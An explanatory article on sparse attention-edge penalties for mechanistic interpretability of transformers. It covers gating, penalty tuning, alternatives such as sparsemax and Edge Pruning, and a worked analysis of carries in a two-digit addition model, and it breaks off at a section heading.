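# Penalising Attention Edges for Interpretability: What Toy Tasks and Language Models Show

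## Attention edges, circuits and the case for using few of them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such networks compute their outputs, in terms a person can follow. Attention makes this hard because an ordinarily trained transformer can pass information between almost any two positions in a text, many times in every layer.

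One remedy is to add a small penalty during training for every pair of positions between which information moves, so that the network keeps only the connections that help it enough to outweigh the penalty. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied this idea to a small model that adds two-digit numbers and to language models of up to seven billion parameters. They report that the resulting networks perform about as well as before, use a tiny fraction of the connections and are much easier to interpret. The strength of the claim about interpretability depends on what counts as a connection and on what it takes to show that someone has understood a network correctly.

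### How a transformer moves information

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in many models that do arithmetic, single digits. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layer 9 can therefore still use what layer 2 added, unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

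A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. It acts on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Several attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Without attention, a language model would have to predict the next token from the current one alone.

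Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position i, the head computes a score for each position it can read from by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at that position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. In models that predict the next token, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

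Elhage and colleagues point out that attention involves two separate operations. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is passed on. The grid of weights that papers print as an "attention pattern" shows only where the information comes from.

Softmax never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, which is a problem for anyone who wants few connections. Suppose a head is updating the position of "sat" in "the cat sat", and the scores are 0 for "the", 5 for "cat" and 1 for "sat" itself. Softmax replaces each score s with exp(s) and divides by the total. The exponentials are 1, about 148.4 and about 2.7, so the weights are about 0.0066, 0.9756 and 0.0179. Nearly everything comes from "cat", but "the" still contributes. If the score for "the" drops to −10, its weight falls to about 0.0000003, which is still positive.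 Only a score of minus infinity would give a weight of zero, and designers use that score to block later tokens.

Small attention weights can still matter. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and a long enough vector makes up for a small weight. Small weights also add up. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of their parameters fixed at zero. One of their models tracks how deeply a list is nested by using a head that averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Each of the head's n attention weights is roughly 1/n, and the answer depends on all of them together, so deleting the small weights would delete the computation. Draye and colleagues put a gate, a 0-or-1 switch, on each connection because shrinking the softmax weights would leave information flowing.

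### Three things that papers call an edge

An attention edge is one query-key pair in one attention head: a route by which one token position reads from another. In the three-token example a single head has six of them, because "the" can read only from itself, "cat" from two positions and "sat" from three. With n tokens the count per head is 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n+1)/2, and a model with L layers of H heads has up to

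L × H × n(n+1)/2

attention edges. A four-layer model with one head per layer, reading twelve tokens, has 312. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve heads, and on a text of 64 tokens that makes 299,520. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number.

Edges also chain across layers. With two layers, information about "the" can reach "sat" directly in either layer, or through "cat", which reads from "the" in layer one and passes the information on in layer two. In the four-layer model with twelve tokens, 364 sequences of positions lead from the first token to the last.

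Other papers use the word "edge" differently. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge in this graph carries one component's output into another's input through the residual stream. They count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, of which their search kept 68 for a task in which the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. These edges do not involve particular pairs of tokens unless the researcher splits the nodes by position. Gao and colleagues define an edge more finely, as a single non-zero entry in a weight matrix, joining, for example, one neuron to one channel of the residual stream.

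A network can be sparse by one of the three counts and dense by another. The nesting-depth mechanism described above has only four edges in the single-weight sense, but its averaging head reads from every earlier position, so that head has as many attention edges as a head can have. A claim of "a hundred times fewer edges" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind of edge was counted.

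A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, and a circuit edge is a connection within that subset. Researchers choose which kind of connection to count as an edge before they search for a circuit, and this choice limits what they can find. A circuit need not be the smallest possible one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that most work tests only whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

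### Finding a circuit and checking it

Ablation is the simplest test. The researcher removes a component by setting its activation (its output on a given input) to zero or to its average value, then checks how the network's performance changes. Heimersheim and Nanda mildly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both versions risk putting the network into a state that no real text would produce, and neither shows which part of a task the component handled. If ablating a component spoils the completion of "The Colosseum is in", the component may have dealt with the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that it is about a location.

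Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the value that the same component takes on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with three runs of a model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position overwritten by the saved one.

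If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model handles language.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activations from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components restored about 70% of the effect that an ablation had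 removed. The main component was still visible in that case, but it looked much less important.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the model performs, not just one that gives the same outputs. Schoolbook column addition, for example, gives the same answers as any network that adds correctly, so matching answers are no evidence that the network uses that method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual working test in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and the circuit alone should preserve it when activations from another prompt replace everything outside the circuit. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Even a perfect score would show only that the researchers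 had found the right parts, and they would need separate evidence for their account of what each part does.

A computation is legible if a person can state it as steps and use the steps to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. A complete printout of a network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, but it is almost useless for prediction by hand. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring legibility by how much more accurately people predict unseen behaviour when given the explanation. For example, if the bracket-counting model averages the bracket signal over the text, a longer list should dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model did fail in this way.

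### The argument for sparsity

With these terms in place, the case for charging a network for its attention edges runs as follows.

1. Many internal solutions fit the same data. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. A network could in principle store something close to a table of their sums, or add column by column and carry, or mix several partial methods, and produce identical answers.

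2. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer a simple solution, since the loss it minimises depends only on the outputs. Draye and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem.

3. A cost per edge removes routes that do not earn their keep. An edge survives only if cutting it would harm the predictions by more than the edge costs.

4. Fewer routes leave fewer hypotheses to test, so a person has a better chance of finding the one that is true.

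The second step slightly overstates the case. Every training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The architecture, the starting weights and the common penalty on large weights all contribute to it. The argument depends only on the weaker and more plausible claim that nothing in this usual mix favours solutions with few attention edges, a preference that the attention-edge penalty adds.

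The number of edges matters in the fourth step because any subset of them might, in principle, be the circuit. The small four-layer model has 312 possible edges and so 2³¹² subsets, a 94-digit number. That is too many to search, so researchers rank edges or heads by their individual effects and keep the top of the list, which can give the wrong answer when there are backups. If only ten edges carry anything, there are 1,024 subsets and a computer can try them all. Unlike softmax, a closed gate also establishes, without any experiment, that nothing passed directly along that edge on that input.

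### What the argument takes for granted

None of this guarantees a readable network, because the argument rests on further assumptions. The experiments on addition, moving objects and language models test these assumptions.

The case for using few edges assumes that the removed routes were redundant. The usual safeguard is to keep the average loss close to its original level while removing edges. But rare inputs barely affect an average, so losing a route that matters once in a hundred thousand sentences could leave the loss almost unchanged. Removing backup routes makes the remaining circuit easier to find, but it may also make the network more fragile. The case also depends on which network one wants to explain. Draye and colleagues do not aim to preserve the circuits of the dense model, which is trained without a penalty, and they expect the extra training to reorganise the computation.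 A legible sparse model is therefore evidence about the dense one only to the extent that the two use the same method.

The complexity must also not just move elsewhere in the network. The penalty counts edges regardless of how much information each one carries, and it doesn't apply to the MLPs. A head often works with vectors of 64 numbers, so a single edge can carry a lot. An adding network, for example, could use a few edges to collect all the digits at one position, where an MLP looks up the sum. Its attention pattern would be simple but wouldn't show how the network does the arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with softmax linear units, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that only a few respond strongly. Many neurons became easier to interpret, but the weakly active ones still encoded many unrelated things at once, and a later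 normalisation step could amplify them again.

Finally, the case for using few edges depends on small circuits being legible. Gao and colleagues, whose main measure is the number of edges in a circuit, concede that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". To check that their models used methods a person could understand, they interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand. They chose the tasks for their apparent simplicity, and each took about one researcher-day. Circuit size also does not show what the remaining parts represent. Barez and colleagues note that a network's concepts need not match any natural human description, and penalising edges does not directly favour concepts that do.

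## How a network is made to pay for each attention edge

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, introduced the penalty on attention edges for a transformer that predicts how objects move. Draye and colleagues later adopted it. The penalty increases the training loss for every gate likely to be open.

### The gate

An attention head already computes a dot product between the query at position i and the key at position j. The method uses this number a second time. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns it into a probability, and a random draw with that probability sets the gate:

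Aᵢⱼ ~ Bern(σ(qᵢ·kⱼ))

Bern(p) stands for a draw that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The head then computes

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)] V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The number dₖ is the length of a key vector. Standard attention also divides the scores by √dₖ before the softmax, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme weights. The gate uses the undivided score.

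Suppose dₖ is 4 and one query meets three keys:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score q·k | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Probability that the gate is open | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Softmax weight | 0.798 | 0.178 | 0.024 |

In about 47% of draws, only the gate for token 1 is open, and the head outputs 0.798·v₁ without rescaling the remaining weight to 1. In another 47%, the gates for tokens 1 and 2 are both open, and the output is 0.798·v₁ + 0.178·v₂. In about 2%, all three gates are closed and the head outputs nothing.

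Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, whereas gate probabilities depend on the scores themselves. Subtracting 3 from all three scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged but lowers the gate probabilities to 0.5, 0.047 and 0.0009. The gates can therefore switch a head off for a query that requires no information from other tokens. Without gates, the head would always read from at least one token, because softmax weights sum to 1.

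The gate adds no parameters, so a pretrained model's weights fit the new architecture directly. The random draws disturb the model at first, since an edge with a score of 0 is now closed half the time. Draye and colleagues note that adding a positive constant inside the sigmoid would open all gates at the start of training, but they found this unnecessary because the models regained their original performance within a few training steps.

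### Counting edges, and why the papers name two penalties

The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities. In the example it is 0.953 + 0.5 + 0.018 = 1.47. For a whole grid of gates it is

E|A| = Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

with the sum running over all pairs of positions. Draye and colleagues add this up over the model and charge for the total, while the original version charges for paths through several layers, which a later section takes up.

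The same paper calls this both an L0 and an L1 penalty. An L0 penalty is proportional to the number of non-zero items, and an L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Each gate is 0 or 1, so the number of open gates is an L0 count. The expected value of that count is the sum of the probabilities that each gate is open. Probabilities are never negative, so this sum is also their L1 norm, and both names describe the same quantity.

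The number of open edges changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. Its expected value is smooth, which makes training possible. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) had already used random gates in this way to remove individual weights, and *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how gradient descent can then reduce the expected count directly. A weight's gate has its own learned parameter and the same chance of being open on every input, whereas an attention gate depends on the query and key, so the same head can open an edge in one sentence and close it in the next.

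The slope of each gate's penalty is σ(q·k) × (1 − σ(q·k)), which in the example comes to 0.045, 0.25 and 0.018. The penalty pushes hardest on the gate of token 2, which is equally likely to be open or closed, and only weakly on a gate that is almost certainly open. A firmly established edge therefore takes longer to remove than an uncertain one.

### Training through a switch

The prediction loss needs a slope as well, and here the random draw gets in the way. Raising a score from 0 to 0.01 almost always leaves the gate where it was, so the loss doesn't change. On the rare occasions when the gate flips, the loss jumps. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes a way round this. For a two-way switch it works as follows:

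1. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = ln(u/(1 − u)).
2. Add the noise to the score, divide by a temperature T and apply the sigmoid, which gives s = σ((q·k + g)/T).
3. Set the gate to 1 if s is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
4. When computing gradients, treat the gate as if it had been s.

The gate opens exactly when q·k + g is positive. That happens with probability σ(q·k), so the procedure gives the required distribution. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which puts switches of this kind on individual weights, writes the last two steps as one formula:

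gate = stop[1(s > 0.5) − s] + s

Here 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if s is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" blocks gradients through the bracket. The two copies of s cancel in the value, so it is exactly 0 or 1, but the gradient still passes through the last s. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient.

The gradient is an approximation whose quality depends on the temperature T. Suppose the score is 0 and the random draw is u = 0.7. At T = 1, s is 0.7, the gate opens, and the slope of s with respect to the score is 0.21. At T = 0.1, s is 0.9998 and the slope drops to about 0.002. With u = 0.5, the slope at T = 0.1 is 2.5. A low temperature therefore gives mostly tiny gradients and occasionally a large one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a paper on better gradient estimators for discrete choices, describes this trade-off as low bias in return for high variance.

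Under these formulas, a closed gate still receives a gradient, because the estimated benefit of opening it depends on the token's softmax weight and value vector, which the head computes anyway. Training can therefore reopen an edge that turns out to be useful. The randomness should also push gate probabilities towards 1 for edges that matter and towards 0 for the rest. A gate with probability 0.5 adds half an edge to the penalty, but later layers cannot rely on its message because it arrives only half the time.

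### What still gets past a closed gate

A closed gate guarantees only that the token's value vector does not enter the sum. The token can still influence the head's output in two ways, though both are inferred from the equations rather than measured in a trained model.

A token with a closed gate can still affect the output, and one way is through the softmax denominator. Lei and colleagues write the output as a fraction with the gates only in the numerator, so the denominator still sums the exponentiated scores of all keys. In the example with only the first gate open, the output is 0.798·v₁. It would be 0.971·v₁ if token 2 were absent from the text, so token 2 shrinks the output by 18% even though its gate is closed. If token 3's score rose from −4 to −1 and its gate stayed closed, the output would fall to 0.736·v₁.

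Closed tokens can only make the head's whole message larger or smaller, without changing the mix of values in it, because all open edges of a query share one denominator. The effect may still be large. Suppose a head with dₖ = 64 has one open key with a score of 4 and 63 closed keys with scores of −4. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which gives the open token a weight of only about 0.04. The closed tokens would then determine most of the message's scale. Training can counteract this with wider gaps between scores or longer value vectors, so the effect in a real model has to be measured.

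Designers could remove this influence by setting closed scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The open token in the example would then get a weight of exactly 1. But if all of a query's gates were closed, the softmax would divide by zero, so the head would need a special rule for a case that the penalty encourages.

A closed gate can also carry information, because whether it opens depends on the key, which depends on the token. For example, a head might open its gate when the digit it attends to is 5 or more and close it otherwise. The receiving position then gets either a value vector or nothing, and later layers can use the absence of a vector as a signal that the digit is below 5. On those inputs the edge count is zero, although the output depends on the digit. If all ten digits are equally common, this gate uses half an edge on average, compared with a full edge for a gate that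 always opens, so the penalty favours it.

A picture of the open edges on a single input can therefore omit a token that the answer depends on. To find such a token, a researcher has to change it and see whether a gate opens or the output changes. In one analysis, Draye and colleagues assign closed pairs an attribution of exactly zero, which saves a lot of computation. That analysis holds the attention pattern fixed while tracing effects, so it would miss both of these influences.

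### How strong the penalty should be

The simplest way to set the strength is to choose a fixed weight and train the network on

prediction loss + weight × expected number of edges

Draye and colleagues did this for their sparse addition model. Nobody knows the right weight in advance. Lei and colleagues found that their model was sensitive to the weight, and that setting it too high produced a network with no connections. Such a network could not add two numbers because it could not combine their digits.

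The collapse makes sense because, at the start of training from scratch, the network has not yet learned to use the digits, so closing the edges to them reduces the penalty without lowering accuracy. Edges may also be useful only in combination, since one digit of a sum is little help without the other. A penalty can therefore stop a network from learning the task, even if the same penalty would do no harm once the network was trained.

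The alternative is to fix the acceptable loss and let training find the weight. Draye and colleagues ask for the fewest expected edges subject to CE ≤ τ. Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, and τ is a target at or near the loss of the original model. They turn the constraint into a contest between two quantities:

max over λ > 0, min over θ of [edges + λ(CE − τ)]

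Here θ is all the network's weights, and λ is a multiplier that sets how much the loss counts. Training alternates between updating θ to lower the bracketed expression and updating λ to raise it.

This scheme, called GECO, comes from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018), which introduced it for variational autoencoders, networks that compress data such as images into a short code and reconstruct the data from it. These networks also have to trade compression against accurate reconstruction. When a fixed weight balanced the two, changing it altered the reconstructions in sudden jumps. Rezende and Viola argue that users can state an acceptable reconstruction error much more easily than a good value for the weight. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) later combined the scheme with an L0 penalty, also for autoencoders.

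Rezende and Viola update the multiplier by

λ ← λ × exp(η(CE − τ))

written here with cross-entropy in place of their reconstruction error, and with η for the step size. Multiplying by an exponential keeps λ positive. Suppose λ is 10, η is 0.1 and the target τ is 2.00.

- **Loss below target.** At a loss of 1.90, λ is multiplied by exp(−0.01) and falls to 9.90. The prediction loss now counts for slightly less, and the network closes more gates.
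- **Loss above target.** At a loss of 2.20, λ is multiplied by exp(0.02) and rises to 10.20. Accuracy counts for more, and useful edges can reopen.

Because λ multiplies the loss, a lower λ means a stronger penalty on edges. In units of the loss, the penalty for one edge is 1/λ, which starts at 0.10 in this example. If the loss stayed 0.10 below the target for a hundred updates, λ would fall to about 3.7 and the penalty per edge would rise to 0.27. The penalty keeps growing until the loss reaches the target.

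The loss on a single batch is noisy, so Rezende and Viola base the update on a moving average. Lei and colleagues do the same, and also start λ at a high value so that the network first learns to predict and loses edges only once its error is below the target. As printed, their update places the step size outside the exponential, so any step size other than 1 would keep changing λ even when the error is exactly on target. The form given by Rezende and Viola is therefore safer. Draye and colleagues report that when the loss suddenly jumped at around 100,000 steps in the training of OLMo-7B, the automatic control weakened the penalty and let the model recover.

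The researcher still has to choose the target loss τ. A target very close to the original loss slows training down, and a looser one speeds it up at some risk to performance. Because the scheme keeps raising the penalty on edges while the loss is below τ, a working controller should produce a final loss near τ. The informative result is the number of edges the network still needs at that loss.

### Other ways to thin out attention

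Simply adding an L1 penalty on the softmax weights would have no effect. For each query, the weights are positive and sum to 1, so the penalty is 1 for every possible pattern and its gradient is zero. Other penalties could concentrate the weights on a few tokens, but softmax would still leave the rest above zero.

Researchers can also train an ordinary model and ignore all attention weights below a threshold. Lei and colleagues object that the relevant token need not have the largest weight. If an object's movement depends on only one other object, the model must put some weight on that object but can spread the rest over irrelevant ones. A threshold may then keep false connections or drop the true one.

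Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. In the running example, the scores after division by √dₖ are 1.5, 0 and −2, so the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) points out that softmax and sparsemax solve the same optimisation problem with different regularisers. A family of functions called α-entmax connects them, with softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Any α above 1 can produce zeros. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) lets each head learn its own α, so that some heads become sparse and others stay close to softmax.

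Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores for each query and discards the rest. On the three scores of the example, the mechanisms give these weights:

| Mechanism | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.798 | 0.178 | 0.024 |
| α-entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Softmax with only the first gate open | 0.798 | 0 | 0 |

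Sparsemax has two advantages over the gates. It needs no random draws, and its threshold depends only on the tokens that keep some weight, so a small change in an excluded token's score has no influence through the denominator. But neither sparsemax nor α-entmax penalises edges. The number of non-zero weights depends on how far apart the scores are, and training only for prediction does not reward moving them further apart than prediction requires. The weights also still sum to 1, so every query keeps at least one edge.

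That minimum is far too high. After sparse post-training (further training of a finished model with the penalty switched on), the GPT-2 model of Draye and colleagues uses 0.22% of its attention edges on texts of 64 tokens. Each head has 2,080 possible edges on such a text, so it uses about five on average for 64 queries. Top-k attention with k = 1 would keep 64 edges, roughly fourteen times as many, and most of them would be unnecessary.

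A fixed k can also be too small. The bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues found needs an edge to every earlier token, so no single k suits both this head and one that is idle for most queries. Draye and colleagues add that imposing top-k on a trained model immediately breaks its performance. Their penalty builds up gradually, which gives the network time to adjust.

### Masking a model without retraining it

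*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses very similar mathematics for a different purpose. Edge Pruning freezes all of a model's weights and trains only a set of masks, to find the circuit the model uses for one task. Its edges are links between components, as in the work of Conmy and colleagues, not pairs of tokens.

Each link has a mask z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets

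z × (normal activation) + (1 − z) × (activation from a corrupted prompt)

where the corrupted prompt is, for example, the same sentence with another name in it. A mask of 0 thus replaces a signal with a plausible wrong one, as in activation patching. The gate of Lei and colleagues replaces it with zero. Zero is a risky choice for a frozen model that never met such gaps in training, but a network that trains with closed gates can adapt to them.

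The masks use the hard concrete distribution, which the 2017 paper on L0 regularisation introduced. It takes a continuous random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range (here to −0.1 and 1.1), then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The mask therefore has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and between those values it has a gradient that training can use. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) describes the penalty as the probability that a gate (here, a mask) is active. At the end of training, Bhaskar and colleagues round each mask to 0 or 1 using a threshold such as 0.5.

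Draye and colleagues set a target for the loss and minimise the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues instead set a target for sparsity, enforce it with multipliers that adjust during training, and minimise the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. Their masks are also the same for every prompt in a task, while attention gates change with each input.

On a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as the one from Conmy and colleagues' search, with over 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a stricter test on two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes what share of the letters so far are x's. Edge Pruning recovered the correct circuit of both exactly.

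In CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code with 13 billion parameters, the method reduced about 3.87 million edges to 1,041 for evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". Accuracy fell only from 82% to 79.25%. The researchers examined just a small region of this circuit and left a full interpretation to later work. They warn that a circuit can reproduce the full model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

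Edge Pruning explains an existing model but cannot make it simpler, because it keeps the weights frozen. If the network spreads a computation over thousands of links, the mask has to keep them or lose accuracy. The attention-edge penalty also changes the weights, so the network can move the computation onto fewer links.

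## Two-digit addition with and without the penalty

Addition makes a convenient first test of the penalty, because people already have a step-by-step method for it and can compare a network's attention edges with the steps. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, open with an addition model and describe it in a short appendix. (This is the same work as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, under another title.)

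The paper compares two transformers trained on two-digit addition, each with four layers and one attention head per layer. The vocabulary has thirteen tokens: the ten digits, "+", "=" and "?". Each model reads a sequence of these tokens and learns to predict the sum. One is an ordinary transformer, while the other has gates on its attention edges and is trained with a penalty on open gates, whose strength stays fixed throughout training. Both models give the right answer on the sums illustrated in the paper.

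In the standard model, every position attends to positions all over the sequence, and Draye and colleagues describe the information about each token as dispersed across all of them. They consider the model's method of addition extremely hard to recover, even in such a small network. In the sparse model, they find an orderly attention pattern in the first two layers (0 and 1). In layer 0, each digit of the answer reads from the digits of its own column. In layer 1, it reads a carry, but only on sums that have one. They illustrate this with one sum that has a single carry and another that has two, and conclude that the sparse model has learned "crisp and localised mechanisms that are immediately amenable to interpretation".

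The pattern resembles the method children learn at school. Working through a few sums by hand shows how much of that method the pattern is evidence for.

### Two sums and the edges they need

The written description doesn't give the layout of the sequence or state which positions may read from which. One layout that fits the thirteen tokens is

2 1 + 3 4 = ? ? ?

where the three question marks are the hundreds, tens and units places of the answer, and an answer below 100 starts with a zero. If every position can read from every other, these nine tokens have 9 × 9 = 81 attention edges per layer and 324 in the whole network. If positions can read only from themselves and from earlier ones, the numbers are 45 and 180. Softmax keeps all of them above zero in the standard model.

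The direction of reading affects how the model adds as well as the number of edges. In a model that reads only leftwards, the tens place can't read from the units place on its right. The model would have to compute the carry earlier in the sequence, for example at the last digit of the second number, which would take an extra edge. The pattern that Draye and colleagues describe is simplest if positions can read in both directions, or if the model writes its answers backwards. The rest of this example uses the nine-token layout with reading in both directions.

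| | 21 + 34 = 055 | 47 + 85 = 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, units place | reads 1 and 4 | reads 7 and 5 |
| Layer 0, tens place | reads 2 and 3 | reads 4 and 8 |
| Layer 1, tens place | reads nothing | reads the carry from the units place |
| Layer 1, hundreds place | reads nothing | reads the carry from the tens place |
| Open edges | 4 | 6 |
| Share of 324 | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The sequence contains no token for a carry, so the tens place "reads the carry" by reading from the units place, whose vector reflects the digits 7 and 5 after layer 0. The hundreds place can read from the tens place at the same time, because 4 and 8 already make 12 and the hundreds digit will be 1 with or without a carry from the units.

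These counts also suggest that the standard model's picture is messier than the computation behind it. Nine positions in four layers make 36 queries, and on 21 + 34 only two of them need to retrieve anything. The sparse model can leave the other 34 empty, whereas the standard model has to attend somewhere for every query, even if later layers ignore the result. Some of its dispersed attention is therefore probably unused. Applying a masking method such as Edge Pruning to the standard adder, with pairs of tokens as edges, would show how many edges that model needs. Without this control, it is unclear how much the two pictures exaggerate the difference between the models.

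### Where the hundreds digit comes from

A harder case is the pair

47 + 56 = 103
43 + 56 = 099

The tens digits are 4 and 5 in both sums and add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 1 only if the units produce a carry. It is 1 in the sum with 7 + 6, which produces a carry, and 0 in the sum with 3 + 6, which does not.

Suppose the network has only the edges in the table above. After layer 0, the tens place has received 4 and 5 in both sums. The carry from the units reaches the tens place only in layer 1, the same layer in which the hundreds place reads from the tens place, so the hundreds place receives the same vector for both sums. The network therefore outputs the same hundreds digit for both, and one answer is wrong. (This ignores the small influence that tokens behind closed gates have through the softmax denominator.) A network that adds correctly needs another route from the units digits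 to the hundreds place, and there are at least four candidates.

| Route | What the hundreds place reads | Edges on 47 + 56 | Edges on 43 + 56 | Average over all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | the tens place in layer 2, once the carry from the units has arrived there | 1 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Two places | the tens place and the units place, both in layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tens digits first | both tens digits in layer 0, then the units place in layer 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.045 |
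| All digits | all four digits in layer 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averages cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99 and count only edges into the hundreds place. Except on the all-digits route, they are calculated with gates opening as rarely as the route allows.

- **Chain.** The tens column overflows if its digits sum to 10 or more, which 45% of pairs do, or if they sum to 9 (10% of pairs) and a carry arrives (45% of the time). That makes 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.495.
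- **Two places.** The edge to the tens place opens when the tens digits sum to 9 or more, on 55% of sums. The edge to the units place opens whenever the units carry, on 45%. It can't open more selectively, because the hundreds place has received nothing about the tens digits when layer 1 computes its gates.
- **Tens digits first.** The hundreds place always reads two digits in layer 0. Its query in layer 1 can therefore reflect whether they sum to 9, and the gate to the units place opens only when that is so and there is a carry, on 4.5% of sums.

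A penalty on the total number of edges favours the chain. But the chain uses layer 2, and Draye and colleagues mention carries only in layer 1. Their caption says the model attends to the carry "only if it is needed", which fits the route that reads the tens digits first. That route uses about four times as many edges as the chain. Training doesn't always find the solution with the fewest edges, so their wording doesn't establish which route the model uses.

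Their example with two carries may not settle it either. Of the 10,000 sums, 2,475 have two carries. In 2,025 of these, the tens digits add up to at least 10 without the carry from the units, as in 47 + 85. In the other 450, about 18%, the hundreds digit depends on that carry. Neither the caption nor the text distinguishes the two kinds.

An attention pattern for 47 + 56 would narrow down the candidate routes, since each opens different edges. An ablation could then confirm which one the network uses. The most informative edge to cut is the one through which the tens place reads from the units place in layer 1. Without the carry, the tens place should give 9 instead of 0. On the chain, the hundreds place should also give 0 instead of 1, because the tens column no longer overflows, so the answer should be 093. On the other three routes, the hundreds digit doesn't depend on that edge, so the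 answer should be 193. The same cut on 47 + 85 wouldn't distinguish the routes, because all four lead to 122.

Ablation is also less risky here than in an ordinary network. Closing this gate puts the tens place in the same state as in any sum without a carry, so the result is unlikely to be caused by an unfamiliar input. If the answer stayed at 103, the carry would have to reach the tens place by a path the picture doesn't show. If the tens digit changed to something other than 9, the edge would be supplying more than a carry.

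Activation patching offers a check in the other direction. A researcher would run the network on 43 + 56 but replace the units place's vector after layer 0 with the one from 47 + 56. If the hundreds place gets its information about the units from that position, directly or through the tens place, the answer should become 103. If it instead attends to all four input digits, it still receives the original 3 and 6, and the answer should be 003.

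### What the attention pattern leaves out

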